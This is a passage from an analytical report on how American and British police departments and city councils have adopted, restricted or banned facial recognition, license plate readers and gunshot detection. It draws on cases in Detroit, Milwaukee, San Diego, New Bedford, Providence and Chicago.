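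Britain would then require by law the check that South Wales Police had failed to make. The announcement sets no limit on the size of a gap and no minimum match threshold, although the size of the gap in the 2023 study depended on the threshold. The Home Office also says that forces will have access in 2027 to a replacement for the retrospective software, and it describes the replacement as accurate and free of bias. It is also spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras.

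## Detroit and Milwaukee: two police departments, opposite decisions

If good test results can end a ban, proof of error should be able to start one, but it did not in Detroit. The city's police wrongly arrested three Black residents after facial recognition searches, and in 2020 the police chief said publicly that the software, used alone, was nearly always wrong. Few American cities had as much proof of error, yet Detroit kept the technology and wrote rules for it. Milwaukee's police stopped using facial recognition in February 2026, when the best algorithms were more accurate than ever and the wrongful arrests that opponents cited had happened elsewhere.

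### Three wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit bought software from DataWorks Plus for $1 million in 2017, and its police used it for nearly two years without a written policy, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. One search was for a man who had stolen watches from a Shinola store in 2018. Michigan State Police software returned Robert Williams's driver's license photo. Detectives put the photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a store employee who had seen the thief only on video. The employee picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in jail.

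Williams sued in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application.

The other two people looked different from the suspects. Michael Oliver, whom police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023 for a carjacking. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, the lead detective knew that no witness had described a pregnant carjacker but did not follow up.

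### The chief's 96 percent

When Williams's case became public in June 2020, Police Chief James Craig apologized and blamed his investigators. He defended the software, saying it had helped police catch the suspect in a 2019 triple shooting at an LGBTQ party, according to ClickOnDetroit's *‘Shoddy investigative work’* (2020).

A few days later he admitted that if officers used the technology alone to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". Techdirt's *Detroit Police Chief Says Facial Recognition Software Involved In Bogus Arrest* (2020) includes his qualification that relying totally on the software would break department policy. Vice (2020) quoted another version, in which police using only the software "would not solve the case 95-97 percent of the time".

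The two versions describe different failures, because a search can fail to solve a case without misidentifying anyone. Craig also gave no count of searches, so his figure is a rough estimate that can't be compared with NIST's error rates.

Captain Aric Tosqui later gave counts of 106 uses, 64 matches and 12 arrests, according to Vice's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work*. Police made 115 requests in all of 2020, so his totals probably cover only that year. That is about 11 arrests for every 100 searches, somewhat more than Miami's seven. The counts do not include how many of the 64 matches were correct, which the council would have needed to test Craig's estimate.

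### The council's vote in 2020

The DataWorks contract expired in July 2020. Police wanted to hold more community meetings before asking for an extension, and the council put off its vote. On September 29 about 30 people spoke against the software, and protesters drove past a council member's house. Ikonomova (2020), in *Detroit facial recognition here to stay; City Council votes to extend contract*, reports that the council then approved a two-year extension by 6 votes to 3.

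Opponents cited studies showing that the software misidentified people of color more often, and some called it racist. Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020) describes their campaign as part of a wider effort to "defund the police" by cutting surveillance programs. Council President Brenda Jones voted no, although she generally supported the police. She said of the equipment, "I cannot support with my head and feel good with my heart", according to Audacy's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*.

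Supporters pointed to violent crime and the limits already in place. In 2019, the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, had approved a policy that allowed searches only for violent crimes and home invasions and treated a match only as a lead. David Martin, an urban studies professor at Wayne State University, found that the number of searches was only about 1 percent of the number of violent crimes that year. He called this "pretty judicious use" in BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition*.

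The record contains less evidence of residents who wanted the software. Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract* describes a "vast majority" of the public comments as opposed, so a few people may have spoken in favor. It also reports that more than 500 businesses had joined Project Green Light, a program that connects their cameras to the police. Those owners evidently wanted police to watch their premises, but they may not have wanted face searches. People who attend a weekday hearing are also a poor sample of a city, so the vote may have reflected support that the hearing did not show.

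The $219,984 contract paid for maintenance and upgrades. If the council had rejected it, police could still have asked the state police for searches, so a rejection would not have been a ban. The contract ran out in September 2022, and the department told BridgeDetroit that it has spent nothing on facial recognition since that year. The department still has an agreement under which the state police run searches for it.

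### The rules in the Williams settlement

In June 2024 Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000, without admitting liability, and agreed to new rules. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), a federal judge can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not propose weaker protections before then. Most of the new rules address a specific mistake made in the three cases.

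| What went wrong | What the rules now require |
|---|---|
| Police put the software's candidate into a lineup with nothing else against the person | A supervisor must first confirm independent, reliable evidence that the suspect committed the crime |
| The lineup included the photograph that the search had found | The lineup may not contain an image from a facial recognition search |
| The employee who picked Williams had not seen the theft | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a lineup |
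| Police treated a search result and a lineup choice as enough for an arrest | The two together are never enough, and two commanders must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing |
| The detective's warrant application left out important facts | The search report must accompany any warrant request |
| Officers had no training in the technology's risks | An officer must complete training before requesting a search |

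A witness now sees the photographs one at a time, shown by an officer who does not know which one shows the suspect. Officers may not tell the witness that the software was involved.

The search report must show the original probe image beside any edited version, list the probe image's defects, and give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returns only one, the resemblance is more likely a coincidence. Each report also includes a warning that any result will be false if the suspect has no photograph in the database.

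Detroit's rules for searches set no minimum hit rate and no limit on demographic gaps. Virginia's lawmakers had tried to keep inaccurate software out, while Detroit's rules are based on the assumption that any software will sometimes name the wrong person, so detectives must find other evidence. These rules will not become obsolete when the software changes, but they depend on supervisors to enforce them.

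### Nine searches in 2025

Detroit police ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, BridgeDetroit reported in spring 2026. The 2025 figure was 91 percent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the stricter policy for the decline. Baltimore police, by comparison, received 811 match reports in 2022.

Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, compared with 60 percent of requests in 2020. If the rate were still 60 percent, the chance of getting one lead or none from nine searches would be under 1 percent. Examiners may have become stricter about what counts as a lead, or detectives may now use the tool only for the hardest cases. Either change would fit the new rules and would not mean that the software had become worse.

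All nine searches concerned Black males. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026), dated April 13, lists one search, in a murder case, that produced a lead. It also reports no searches that violated policy that year.

The department must send its civilian board a yearly evaluation of the technology's "efficacy", but it told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often searches led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement also required an audit of arrests from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a search, and police had to alert prosecutors if no independent evidence supported an arrest. A spokesperson said the audit was complete but did not immediately provide its findings. Without them, nobody outside the department can say whether the three known wrongful arrests were the only ones.

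### Why errors led to rules in Detroit

Both police chiefs who dealt with the arrests blamed detectives, Craig in 2020 and his successor, James White, after Woodruff's arrest. White said that the software had done what it was designed to do and that the lineup was at fault. This explanation was largely correct, though both chiefs had an interest in giving it. A detective who had checked Woodruff's pregnancy against the witnesses' descriptions would have had reason to doubt the match. Better procedure could have prevented the arrests, so it was an obvious remedy. Even Craig's 96 percent figure supported his case, since he offered it as a reason to keep people in charge of the result.

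The timing of the first two cases also favored the police. The department ran the Williams search before it had a policy, and the 2019 policy would have barred a search over stolen watches. Supporters could say in 2020 that the city had already fixed the problem. Woodruff's arrest showed that it had not, because the policy allowed searches in carjacking cases and its safeguards failed.

The next change came through a lawsuit, which encouraged compromise, and Williams's lawyers got what the city would agree to. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reported that Williams said after the settlement that he and his supporters would really like police to "not use it at all". Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, praised the rules in 2026 but said that the number of searches "should be zero", because studies kept finding the software unreliable for darker skin.

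Others in Detroit accept rare use of facial recognition. Victoria Camille, a police commissioner, wants the technology to be a last resort and argues that good relations with residents would make it unnecessary, since "we're all walking facial recognition". Michael Peterson II, who runs the city's violence intervention program, called reliance on it lazy and harmful but conceded that some such tools are helpful.

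Three wrongful arrests were not enough to make Detroit ban facial recognition. This counts against the view that errors move cities to prohibit it, although Detroit's errors did have a large effect on policy. A police department can answer a complaint about mistakes by promising to check its results, and in Detroit that promise eventually became a court-enforceable agreement.

### Biometrica's offer to Milwaukee

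The ACLU of Wisconsin began asking about Milwaukee's practices after a 2024 state appeals court case mentioned a facial recognition search. On April 17, 2025, police told the Fire and Police Commission, a civilian oversight board, that for two or three years they had asked other agencies to run searches for them. The department had no written policy on these searches.

Police also proposed getting their own software from the data company Biometrica. Biometrica would supply two free licenses in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs, which it would keep in its database, according to FOX6's *MPD details facial recognition technology plans; concerns persist*. The people in those photographs had no say in the trade. More accurate software would not have given them a say, and it would have made their pictures more useful to whoever searched them.

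All 29 members of the public who testified that day opposed the plan, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *Facial Recognition*. In May, 11 of the 15 members of the Common Council, the city's legislature, urged Police Chief Jeffrey Norman to reject expanded use, citing the risk of misidentification. The city's Equal Rights Commission, an advisory body, was more open at first. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that it asked city researchers what had gone well and badly elsewhere and whether other cities' safeguards were working. In July the commission voted unanimously against police use.

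Police and Mayor Cavalier Johnson supported the tool on public safety grounds. Johnson's spokesperson argued that identifying and catching criminals reduces crime, the Milwaukee Courier reported. Johnson did not fight for the plan in the end, and after police dropped it, he said he respected the commission's decision to listen to the public.

### The hearing of February 5, 2026

More than 60 residents came to the commission's five-hour meeting on February 5, 2026. Public testimony took about three hours, and all or nearly all of the speakers were opposed. One resident, Bryce Pagel, told a television reporter that he was "split down the middle" because he could see how police might use the software for good (TMJ4, *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns*, 2026).

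Norman told the commission that facial recognition had a place in investigating crimes such as murder, rape and carjacking. He said he was "slow walking" a policy to hear more views. His chief of staff, Heather Hough, asked for some credit for having disclosed the borrowed searches the year before.

About half an hour later, after 10 p.m., Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether police were still using facial recognition. Inspector Paul Lough said they were, "as needed", and confirmed that they still had no written procedure. WUWM's *Milwaukee commission finds out MPD is using facial recognition tech* describes commissioners and the remaining residents as shocked. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Lough said managers gave instructions orally and records went back only to 2024, so no one could check whether police had used the tool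 only for violent crime before then, as Norman had assured.

Bree Spencer, who was chairing the meeting, said the news had reduced her trust in the department. She also raised an objection based purely on legitimacy, saying that this much community opposition would settle the matter for her "even if FRT [facial recognition technology] was the best thing ever".

### What the speakers objected to

Individual speakers at the hearing often raised both kinds of objection. The table lists the main points of testimony from Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* and the other accounts.

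| Speaker | Objection | Would a perfect system resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nadiyah Johnson, technology entrepreneur | False matches are 10 to 100 times as common for Black people | Yes |
| Nadiyah Johnson | The public cannot consent to systems it cannot see, audit or challenge | No |
| Gigi Pomerantz, resident | The software is inaccurate and will stereotype faces by race | Yes |
| Paul Smith, member of the Equal Rights Commission | His father's face can unlock his phone | Yes |
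| Paul Smith | Governments use such cameras to track people they consider enemies | No |
| Caliph Muab-El, resident | Anybody can be misidentified | Yes |
| Caliph Muab-El | The city could not keep its data from federal agencies | No |
| Taleavia Cole, resident | Police put her on a list after she protested her brother's killing | No |
| Nick Onorato, teacher | Immigration agents could search the data | No |
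| James Stein, ACLU of Wisconsin | The system "changes the relationship between the public and the government" | No |
| Amanda Merkwae, ACLU of Wisconsin | Police reports omit searches, and defense lawyers cannot examine the software | Partly, because lawyers would still want to know how police found their client |

Johnson's figure comes from NIST's 2019 comparisons of one photograph with another, not from its search tests. The commission could not have learned how large the gap was in Milwaukee's searches, because police had obtained them through other agencies and did not reliably record them. The city had no accuracy results of its own, although the best published results were excellent.

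In the reported discussion, police answered the efficacy objections by arguing that a match was only a lead, not by citing test results. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project, whom the commission had invited to present, addressed whether the technology helps solve crimes. She later said that even experts find it hard to tell communities whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because police have kept so few records of searches and their outcomes. In *Tech policy expert weighs in on Milwaukee facial recognition tech debate* (Gutierrez), she recommends limited trials that track use and results, and asking vendors to show that their software works on a department's own data. These steps would settle some efficacy disputes, but she also said that the whole community should decide whether to use the tool at all.

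Fung also cited Detroit's settlement as a warning that Milwaukee's taxpayers might face a similar cost, so Detroit's errors helped the case for a moratorium in Milwaukee.

### The chief's reasons

Hough announced in an email the next day that the department would stop all use of facial recognition and would not acquire the technology. *The correct call* (Brower, 2026) reproduces part of the email. Hough called the measure both a moratorium and a ban, but it is a moratorium because it lasts until the department completes a policy.

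Hough said that the department still believed the technology was useful for finding violent criminals, but that public trust was more valuable and the department understood the concern, "particularly in light of national circumstances".

The first part means that doubts about the software were not the stated reason. Police stopped using a tool they thought worked, which is the opposite of what the accuracy hypothesis predicts.

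The appeal to public trust does not explain why trust mattered more in February 2026 than before. Norman had known since April 2025 that speakers were unanimously opposed, and since May that most council members were too, yet the searches had continued. The change came on February 5, when commissioners learned that the department was still borrowing searches without a policy. In 2020, the New Orleans council had also acted after learning that police had concealed their searches.

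Hough did not say which national circumstances she meant, but she was most likely referring to the federal immigration crackdown in neighboring Minnesota, which dominated much of the testimony. Agents there had arrested thousands of people and killed two, and videos showed them photographing protesters and using facial recognition to identify detainees. A Milwaukee database could have helped such agents even if local officers had used it only for murders. This is a legitimacy objection, and more accurate searches would have strengthened it.

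Norman also had a practical reason to act first. A 2023 Wisconsin law, Act 12, had taken away the commission's power to write police policy, but the commission could still issue directives to the chief, and three commissioners had openly discussed doing so. By stopping voluntarily, Norman kept control over when the moratorium would end. His respect for public trust may also have been sincere, but the email alone is not enough to tell how much each motive mattered.

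### The police union's reply

The Milwaukee Police Association, the officers' union, said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed". Its statement, which TMJ4's *Milwaukee police chief to ban department's use of facial recognition technology* prints in full, argued that removing tools "risks shifting that danger onto Milwaukee residents". The union wanted oversight and safeguards instead. It said the software could help detectives solve more violent crimes, but gave no figures for Milwaukee.

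The union's president, Alex Ayala, said that victims were waiting for justice. Asked about the booking photographs, he told a reporter that "nothing is going to happen" to a law-abiding person walking a dog, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. Detroit's record contradicts him, because Williams and Woodruff were law-abiding. His assurance also did not address speakers' fears about surveillance of protesters and immigrants.

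The union's best argument was that the chief had gone from having no written rules to banning facial recognition without trying regulation. Detroit had shown that strict rules could cut searches to a handful. But Milwaukee's police had worked on a policy for ten months without finishing it and had kept running searches during that time, so opponents had little reason to trust a promise of safeguards.

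### The moratorium since February

Norman can lift the moratorium himself, because Act 12 gives the chief authority over department policy, but he has promised to work out a formal policy with the commission, the council and the mayor first. The council can change or reject a policy with ten votes, and 11 members had signed the letter against facial recognition. But it cannot intervene until a policy exists, Jannene reports. Ending the moratorium therefore depends on a procedure and does not require the software to reach any level of accuracy.

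The moratorium almost certainly covers borrowed searches. The announcement barred "any and all" use by the department, and police had no software of their own, so a ban that excluded borrowed searches would not have changed what they were doing. The moratorium does not address results that another agency sends unasked. Compliance is also hard to verify, since police in San Francisco and Austin made borrowed searches despite bans. The ACLU of Wisconsin said it was up to Norman to prove that the searches had stopped.

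The Milwaukee County sheriff, Denita Ball, does not answer to Norman. She disclosed in February that she had signed a letter of intent with Biometrica, then dropped the plan. In spring 2026 both departments told WUWM that nothing had changed since.

Facial recognition searches from before the moratorium still matter in court. In *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present*, published by the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, Blake (2026) found in September that prosecutors were still pursuing cases in which police had used the technology at some stage. According to the article, nobody knows how many such cases there are. The ACLU of Wisconsin had reviewed more than a dozen cases that police presented as examples of the technology's use, and many of the police reports did not mention it. The police department did not answer questions about what it tells prosecutors.

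District Attorney Kent Lovern said that his office gives the defense any information it receives about a search. His deputy Matthew Torbenson described a 2021 home invasion and sexual assault in which another agency's search returned about five candidates. Investigators settled on one man after finding other evidence, including an identification by his former wife. The defense received all the candidates' names, whereas Willie Allen Lynch's lawyer in Jacksonville never received such a list.

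Disclosure may not be consistent. Jeffrey Altenburg, the chief deputy district attorney, said police sometimes do not share early leads at first but include them in their reports once other evidence corroborates them. A candidate whom detectives investigated and dropped might therefore never appear in the file, although a defendant could use that name to argue that police had the wrong person. Connor Romenesko of the state public defender's office said his colleagues watch for phrases such as "investigative lead", which can be the only sign of a search. Even when they spot a search, he said, companies reveal too little about how they trained their software for lawyers to challenge a result easily.

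Morales (2026) reported in December, in *Why haven't Milwaukee leaders taken action on Flock cameras?*, that Milwaukee's leaders have been slower to act on license plate readers, which some other Wisconsin communities have banned.

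## License plate readers and gunshot detection: the same question for other police technologies

Dozens of cities and agencies across the United States have ended their relationships with Flock Safety, which supplies license plate readers to thousands of police agencies, according to WAMC's *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line* (2026).

These shutdowns help show whether the pattern seen with facial recognition holds for other police tools. Opponents rarely complained that license plate readers were inaccurate, and police could point to arrests and recovered cars. In Chicago, a central complaint about gunshot detection, which uses microphones to alert police to shootings, was that it did not work, and a city watchdog had figures to support this.

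### How plate readers record and share data

A plate reader photographs every vehicle that passes it. Software turns the plate number into text and stores it with the time, date and place. Flock's cameras also log the make, model and color, according to The New Bedford Light's *Flock furor*. Police can then look up where a vehicle has been, or get an alert when a wanted one drives by. Most of the recorded vehicles belong to people not suspected of a crime.

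License plate readers make mistakes, and a misread plate led San Francisco to restrict its use of them. But an officer can check a plate number by looking at the car, which is far easier than judging whether two photographs show the same stranger.

The more common objection is about who else can search the records. Depending on a department's settings, hundreds or thousands of other agencies may have access. Police in New Bedford, Massachusetts, opted out of nationwide sharing in November 2025, yet about 125 departments could still see what the city's 20 cameras recorded. Deleting records quickly protects people only partly, because a city can't take back what another agency has already looked up.

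Since 2015, California has barred its police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but the law has not stopped the practice. American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance?* describes a class action lawsuit alleging that Flock let out-of-state agencies search San Francisco's data more than 1.6 million times in seven months. In October 2025, the state sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for allegedly sharing data with federal authorities and with police in more than two dozen other states.

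Documented searches for immigration enforcement are harder to count. Berkeley's police limited access to their data after finding that three statewide searches that included the city mentioned immigration or border agencies. In the San Diego newspaper Voice & Viewpoint, Tamrat quotes a local labor leader, Bridgette Browning, who cited an Associated Press finding that the Border Patrol uses plate data nationwide to track people's routines. Browning also accused Flock of hiding a pilot program with the Border Patrol's parent agency. She said the company paused the program once it became public.

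### Cities that ended their contracts, and cities that did not

EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) counts at least 23 jurisdictions that ended, canceled or rejected Flock license plate reader programs between February and December 2025. Austin let its pilot expire in July. In October, the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council halted police use of the readers over concern that Flock had shared data with federal agencies, according to Josephy and Shugart's *City Council Suspends Police Use of Automated Cameras* (2025). The Mountain View, California, city council voted unanimously to end its Flock contract after the police chief disclosed that unauthorized agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year, according to San José Spotlight.

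By September 2026, more than a dozen Massachusetts municipalities had turned off their cameras or ended their contracts, according to WBUR's *Amid community pushback, law enforcement defends Flock cameras* (2026). A Littleton resident told the station, "We didn't agree to be surveilled."

Doubts about whether license plate readers work influenced some decisions. EFF, which campaigns against the technology, says that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the readers work and received none. That lack of evidence became a reason to refuse to spend public money on them.

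Other cities sided with the police and kept their license plate readers, usually with new limits on the data. Cleveland's council voted 9–6 in July 2026 to extend its contract for six months with added privacy rules. "We cannot have the license plate readers go dark," council member Michael Polensek said, according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* reported that San Jose kept its 500 cameras after its police chief listed crimes they had helped to solve, but cut data storage from a year to 30 days. In Newburgh, New York, a vote to cancel the contract failed in August 2026 after council members argued over whether the measure went far enough.

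### San Diego: a tool that everyone agreed was useful

San Diego already had the 30-day limit that San Jose adopted, and it still shut its readers down. The city had been through a similar dispute before. Around 2016, it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, which its Sustainability Department had proposed for monitoring traffic and parking. Police began using the footage to solve crimes in 2018. Residents protested, and by late summer 2020 the whole system was off, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras, republished that account from the San Diego Union-Tribune.

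In 2023 a divided council approved a new network of 500 streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers, which the city installed in 2024. Because a city ordinance requires the council to review each police surveillance tool every year, members had to vote on the readers repeatedly. San Francisco's supervisors, by contrast, have never had to vote on repealing their facial recognition ban.

| Date | Decision | What had happened shortly before |
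|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | Council kept the readers, 5–3 | The city's Privacy Advisory Board had advised stopping until police fixed several problems |
| June 2026 | Council majority continued the contract | News had emerged that police signed another Flock deal without public review |
| October 21, 2026 | Committee voted unanimously to end the contract | The ACLU had sued, and a longtime supporter on the council had changed his mind |
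| November 16, 2026 | Council voted 7–0 to end the program, with two members absent | News had emerged that police had allegedly used the readers to track an officer and a civilian |

Before the December 2025 vote, police said the readers had assisted more than 600 investigations and led to more than 420 arrests and the recovery of 440 stolen vehicles. They also claimed that the readers had aided nearly a third of the 36 homicide investigations in 2024, and that four of those cases would have gone unsolved without them (Figueroa, 2025, *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?*).

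These figures came from the police. The most useful is the department's estimate that four murders would otherwise have gone unsolved, because it is meant to measure what the readers changed, but it is a judgment about what detectives would have done without them. Police also credited the readers with a 20 percent fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024, although the cameras went up only during 2024 and car theft fell nationwide that year.

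In an earlier account, the City of San Diego (2025) reported over 140,000 queries and 294 cases in which the readers played a "key role", or about two cases for every 1,000 queries. This ratio shows how much searching of drivers' movements each of those cases involved. It does not mean that 998 of every 1,000 queries were useless, because one investigation can take many queries.

In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, which advises the city council, found it hard to weigh the benefits of license plate readers against the risks because the city lacked historical data. It asked police to compare their results with ordinary crime statistics and to look for records of how many cases they closed before they had the readers. Its conditions for continuing included a written assurance from Flock that nobody else had accessed the data, a regular review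 of the company's security audits and a proper response to residents' complaints, but not proof that the readers worked.

A council committee unanimously set the board's advice aside. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) reported that most of the hundreds of speakers at the December meeting opposed the readers, but every council member accepted that the readers were effective. Sean Elo-Rivera, who wanted to end the program, said he would not "deny the effectiveness if you are watching everyone, all the time". Marni von Wilpert listed cases the readers had helped solve and refused to give them up over a "theoretical possibility" that the federal government could get the data, according to OB Rag's *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025).

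Soon after the installation, a configuration error had already let other California agencies search the city's database, which the police chief called "an honest miss". Mayor Todd Gloria said the city had fixed the error, and that it audited searches weekly and shared nothing with federal immigration agencies. But police had signed a contract for another Flock product the same month as the council vote, without the public review the ordinance requires for surveillance tools. They said the product was exempt, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

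In October 2026 Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, called for their removal, saying they were causing too much fear during the federal immigration crackdown. On November 12, news broke that police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a civilian, reportedly a domestic violence victim, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a copy of a KPBS report. Raul Campillo, another supporter, then withdrew his backing, giving opponents a likely 6–3 majority, enough to override a veto.

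Campillo's statement is unusually clear evidence of what changed a vote. He turned against the readers because police had misused them, though he still called them "a proven tool for preventing and solving serious crimes". Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers would make "life easier for criminals", but he announced that he would not veto the council's decision, because the technology had lost public trust. He added that every city investment had to be justified when money was short, but he did not give cost as his reason for changing his mind.

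No veto followed, and by noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to have shut off a fixed network of plate readers. The shutdown may not be permanent, since the city approved this network only three years after the earlier one was shut off.

### New Bedford and Providence: bans over a mayor's objection

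New Bedford's police department also suspended its cameras because of an officer's conduct, after a police review found in August 2026 that she had allegedly used them to track her former girlfriend. Protesters shut down a council meeting, and the council then voted unanimously to ask the city to remove or cover the cameras until it had decided on rules, according to GBH's *Flock cameras may not be worth the civil liberties trade off* (2026). The council of Jackson, Mississippi, had complained of this kind of spying in 2020.

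In September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep the cameras off. Lennon (2026) reported in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* that Councilor Shane Burgo said he wanted "tangible" regulation within months, not a permanent ban. Bianchi (2026) reported in *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract* that the city gave Flock notice on October 8 that it would not renew the contract, which expired on November 12.

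Mayor Jon Mitchell nevertheless vetoed the ordinance and proposed his own rules for plate readers, which he said could be "the national model". An ACLU lawyer disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). On November 25 the council overrode the veto by 8 votes to 3, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority. Mitchell said the council had thrown "the baby out with the bathwater" and deprived residents of a tool police needed.

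The New Bedford ordinance is probably a moratorium, since Bianchi calls the measure that Mitchell vetoed temporary, though Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) describes it as a ban. The override had little immediate effect because the cameras were already off and the contract had ended, but it stops the mayor from signing a new contract while the ordinance lasts.

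Providence, Rhode Island, went further, though no scandal involving one of its own officers had been reported. Providence City Council (2026) introduced an ordinance in October to ban the city from using plate readers or signing contracts for similar vehicle-tracking technology. Its sponsors cited reports that immigration agents misuse the readers to surveil and harass residents. Sue AnderBois, a co-sponsor, said students at Rhode Island College had studied audits of the data and found that outside organizations, many of them without a formal agreement with the city's police, had accessed it millions of times.

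AnderBois also said that the readers were "not keeping us safer", but the evidence she gave concerned access to the data, not crime. The council gave the ordinance final approval on December 3, and Mayor Brett Smiley immediately promised a veto, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026) reported that the vote was 9–3, one short of the 10 votes needed for an override.

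The reported debates in these three cities did not involve any independent study of whether plate readers reduce or solve crime. San Diego did not keep its readers, although even opponents accepted that the readers had helped police. The evidence for that help was totals and anecdotes, so a controlled study showing a large benefit might have been more persuasive. But Campillo already believed in the benefit, and a study would not have answered his objection.

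### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 for ShotSpotter, a system made by the company now called SoundThinking. Microphones on rooftops and poles pick up loud bangs. Software locates each bang by comparing when the sound reached each microphone, and estimates whether it was gunfire. Company staff then listen to the recording and decide whether to alert police.

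In August 2021 the city's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021. Police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, about 9 percent. Among alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was about 11 percent. The inspector general also found that some officers treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason to stop or search people there.

The company claimed that the system was 97 percent accurate, and a consulting firm it had hired supported the figure. That figure and the inspector general's 9 percent can both be right because they measure different things. The company counted an alert as correct unless police reported a mistake. Officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether someone fired and left or a firework went off, so they may report nothing. The inspector general counted how often police found evidence, and a real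 shot can leave none. The 97 percent figure therefore probably overstates the system's accuracy, and the 9 percent figure doesn't measure accuracy.

Brandon Johnson promised to end the gunshot detection contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. His campaign called the system unreliable and also pointed to the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot in 2021 after police responded to an alert. Someone had fired a gun, so a perfectly accurate detector would also have sent officers there.

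Johnson announced in February 2024 that the city would not renew the contract, and the service ended that September. Most of the council wanted to keep it. Members voted 34–14 in May for a measure to give the council a say over removing the system from individual wards, and 33–14 in September to let the police superintendent, who supported the system, arrange to keep it. Johnson said that he would veto the September measure and that the council could not force him to sign a contract. Supporters argued that alerts brought officers to wounded people when nobody had called 911. That argument could hold even though only a small share of alerts led to evidence, because saving even a few lives might justify many wasted trips.

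The poor results gave critics an official figure to cite but did not persuade most of the council. The service ended because the mayor had campaigned against it and controlled the contract. If the council had controlled the contract, Chicago would probably have kept the system despite the inspector general's findings.

Two studies published in 2024 gave critics more support. Nathan Connealy, Eric Piza and colleagues compared parts of Chicago that got the microphones with similar areas without them and found no reduction in shootings. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls after a district got the system, apparently because alerts kept officers busy. Neither study directly shows how many wounded people the alerts helped police reach.

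Chicago's homicides fell sharply in 2025, the first full year without the system, which undercuts predictions that violence would rise once the microphones were gone. But the drop does not show that the microphones were useless, since killings also fell in many other American cities that year.

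## What ended, kept or started the bans: the cases compared

Cities' decisions about police tools, including facial recognition, have not consistently followed the evidence. Chicago shut off one tool after poor published results, but San Diego shut off another that even its opponents considered useful. The table lists the grounds for each restriction, later evidence, officials' stated reasons for their next decision, and what happened in practice. It includes Detroit, which never imposed a ban, and two cases about other police tools.

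| Case | Grounds at the start | Later evidence | Reasons cited for the next decision | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 ban | Surveillance, civil rights, racial injustice | Better federal test scores, nothing on the city's own searches | No vote on the ban itself; crime and paperwork for looser rules around it | Ban stands; at least five borrowed searches |
| New Orleans, 2020 ban | Concealed police use, bias | 13 searches, no arrest of anyone matched | 2022 repeal: murders, staffing. 2025 refusal to expand: immigration law, need for study | Limited searches legal; live alerts reportedly continue |
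| Virginia, 2021 ban | Secret trials, public control, errors | 15 algorithms passed the state's standard; no data on police searches | 2022: crime, police demand, an accuracy rule. 2026: none | Few known users; the ban returned |
| Baltimore, 2021 ban | Distrust of surveillance, errors | No test of the police's system | Homicides, lack of political will | Police searched throughout |
| California body cameras, 2020 ban | Errors, identity checks on everyone | None gathered by the state | Theft and police opposition | Expired in 2023 |
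| New York schools, 2020 moratorium | Scanning of children, little public input | State study: risks may outweigh benefits | False matches, no parental consent, no proven benefit | Indefinite ban on facial recognition only |
| Vermont, 2020 moratorium | Part of a police reform package | None reported | Workload in child abuse cases | One exception; the rest stands |
| South Wales, 2020 halt | Court ruling: too much discretion, no bias check | Laboratory test | The test, new rules | Live scanning resumed |
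| Essex, 2025 pause | A study that found bias | Second test found no significant bias | The second test, new procedures | Live scanning resumed |
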